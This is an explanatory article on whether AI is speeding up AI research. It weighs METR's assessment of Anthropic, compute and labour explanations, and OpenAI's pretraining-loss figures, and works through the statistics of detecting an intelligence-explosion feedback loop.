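*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

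Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Because METR saw that evidence, its overall judgement deserves more weight than the benchmark scores alone would justify, but outsiders can't check it.

### More staff, more compute or better algorithms

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

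Hiring is the least likely explanation for a change of pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, in which case new staff cannot explain it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

People could also have found better methods without much help from AI, as they have before. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures, separate trends for ordinary and reasoning models best described earlier progress, with the reasoning trend two to three times as steep. The steeper trend began when companies started using more reinforcement learning and letting models think for longer. These changes can explain it without a feedback loop.

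Compute is harder to rule out. METR is confident that the compute used to train finished models has not been growing faster than before. But Denain and Wu explain that companies also use compute to test ideas, produce artificial training data and train models that they never release. This research compute could have grown faster even if the compute for final training runs did not.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt:

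software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has good reason to give them more compute. Tadepalli calculates that in that case AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. As a rough check, if labour and research compute rise in the same proportion, labour contributes 55% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

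Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, while METR saw internal figures that he did not. The two may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is also partly responsible for the share of the speed-up that came from the extra compute. But that feedback loop would depend on spending, and it would weaken if the supply of chips stopped growing.

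### How much faster the researchers must be

Twice as much progress requires far more than twice as much research labour, if compute stays on its old path. Cotra works backwards from the doubling:

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If training compute keeps to its old growth rate, efficiency has to supply the whole acceleration, so it must improve two to three times as fast as before.
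2. Finding these improvements takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments stays on trend, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the boost to labour must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. By now it may be about tenfold.

Anthropic employees reported a similar figure in informal polls on Slack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those who use the best internal model think it makes them about 12 times as productive, twice what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, so the agreement between the figures adds little support.

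Other assumptions imply that a much smaller productivity gain is needed. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that making researchers 3.5 times as productive would double the overall pace of research. Greenblatt's formula gives the same figure if research compute stays on trend, since 3.5 to the power 0.55 is about 2. If research compute also doubles relative to its trend, doubling researchers' productivity is enough. Doubling the pace of research could therefore require AI to make researchers twice, 3.5 times or ten times as productive, depending on the assumptions.

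In the condition r · u · c > 1, u is the gain in research effort from each point on the capabilities index. A tenfold gain would make u much higher than a twofold gain would, and could raise the estimate of r · u · c from below 1 to above it.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Jakub Pachocki published in November 2026, uses a different measure of progress, pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

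The loss has fallen much faster in 2026 than before, but the earlier progress was unusually slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously over that time, but mainly through reasoning and other training after pretraining, which this measure leaves out. Even ordinary progress would therefore have looked like a sharp acceleration once pretraining began to improve again.

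Some of the change could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the score, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Zvi doubts it, but adds that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall in loss mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only a smaller part to automation. METR's explanation for Anthropic is quite different. OpenAI's explanation does not rule out a feedback loop there, and AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models, but the faster fall in loss is only weak evidence for such a loop. Pachocki expects that AI could conceivably produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He bases this forecast on what happened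 in mathematics, where testing an idea usually requires much less computation.

### Evidence that would separate the loops

Under the software loop, progress would speed up even if compute stayed fixed, whereas under the hardware and economic loops it would follow the supply of compute. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how much compute a company uses, what the compute is used for, and who pays for it.

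| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Progress speeds up as AI improves, with training and research compute fixed | The software loop |
| Progress speeds up only as spending on compute rises, and AI's earnings pay for it | The economic loop |
| AI designs better chips, compute per dollar rises faster, and AI progress follows | The chip technology loop |
| Robots build chip factories faster, and AI progress follows the number of chips | The chip production loop |
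| Progress follows new hiring, or spending by outside investors | No feedback from AI is necessary |

Neither company has held its compute fixed, so nobody has yet observed the first case directly. A company could test it by giving similar research teams the same compute and deadline but AI systems of different ages. If teams with newer systems found more improvements, the gain would come from better AI. Repeating the test each year would show whether the gain was growing faster than research was getting harder. It would also provide better data on efficiency, the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations of a software intelligence explosion.

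METR's study of the NanoGPT contest comes closest to such a test, because it compares what different AI systems achieve for a given amount of money. But small experiments can miss improvements that matter only in large models. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to reduce the memory that a language model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its benefits were not obvious. It became important as models grew. In a record of past progress, the gain would look like better software, although the software became useful only with more hardware.

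Epoch AI suggests that most software progress might come from better training data rather than new algorithms. If people wrote or selected that data, a company could get much better results from the same compute without any contribution from AI researchers. A test of the software loop therefore also has to track spending on data.

### Why one fast year is not enough

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on an index and gained 20 in the past year. Progress has doubled, but this could happen in several ways:

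| What changed | Gain in the past year | Gain in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary burst, after which the old pace returns | 20 | 10 |
| A single, lasting jump to twice the old speed | 20 | 20 |
| A pace that rose exponentially all year and continues to do so | 20 | 70 |

METR's main benchmark result compares one average pace with another, so it cannot distinguish these cases by itself. The AI Futures Project used a speed-up from AI of 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November, and this increase favours the third case. But both figures are uncertain, and a pace that has risen all year could still stop rising. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

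A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Over this time OpenAI grew about 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. For example, if one of two companies starts with 90% of their combined revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows 10-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The same can happen with an index of AI progress if a faster company takes the lead.

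### How many improvements an observer must see

Li and colleagues calculate how much evidence an observer needs, under very favourable conditions, to tell whether software improvements arrive at a constant rate, which makes growth exponential, or at a rate that rises a little with every improvement. Improvements arrive at random moments, and each one multiplies software efficiency by the same factor. The observer sees every improvement and knows the initial rate.

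If each improvement raises efficiency by a fraction h, it raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by

ℓ = (λ − β) · ln(1 + h)

After n improvements, the evidence for acceleration is roughly proportional to ℓ² · n³. It builds up slowly at first, because the two possibilities begin with identical rates, and much faster once they have moved apart. The number of improvements needed to keep the chance of either mistake below 5% is approximately

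n ≈ 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

This approximation is most accurate when improvements are small. The table gives the exact numbers for the earlier example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The times are averages, assuming growth really is accelerating.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Months until then | Months left before the mathematical singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
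| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Acceleration is easiest to recognise early if progress consists of many small steps. If it comes in doublings, the observer becomes sure only after research is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Feedback just above the threshold is especially hard to detect. If the difference between λ and β were a tenth as large, the observer would need to see about 600 improvements of 1% to be sure, instead of 130.

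Real observers do not know the original rate with certainty. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that this would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%. If observers also have no idea how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements is enough to detect every possible case. Outsiders usually see finished models, each combining many improvements, and only a few appear each year. Staff at AI companies can follow individual improvements, so they could recognise acceleration much sooner. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms become more efficient, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers.
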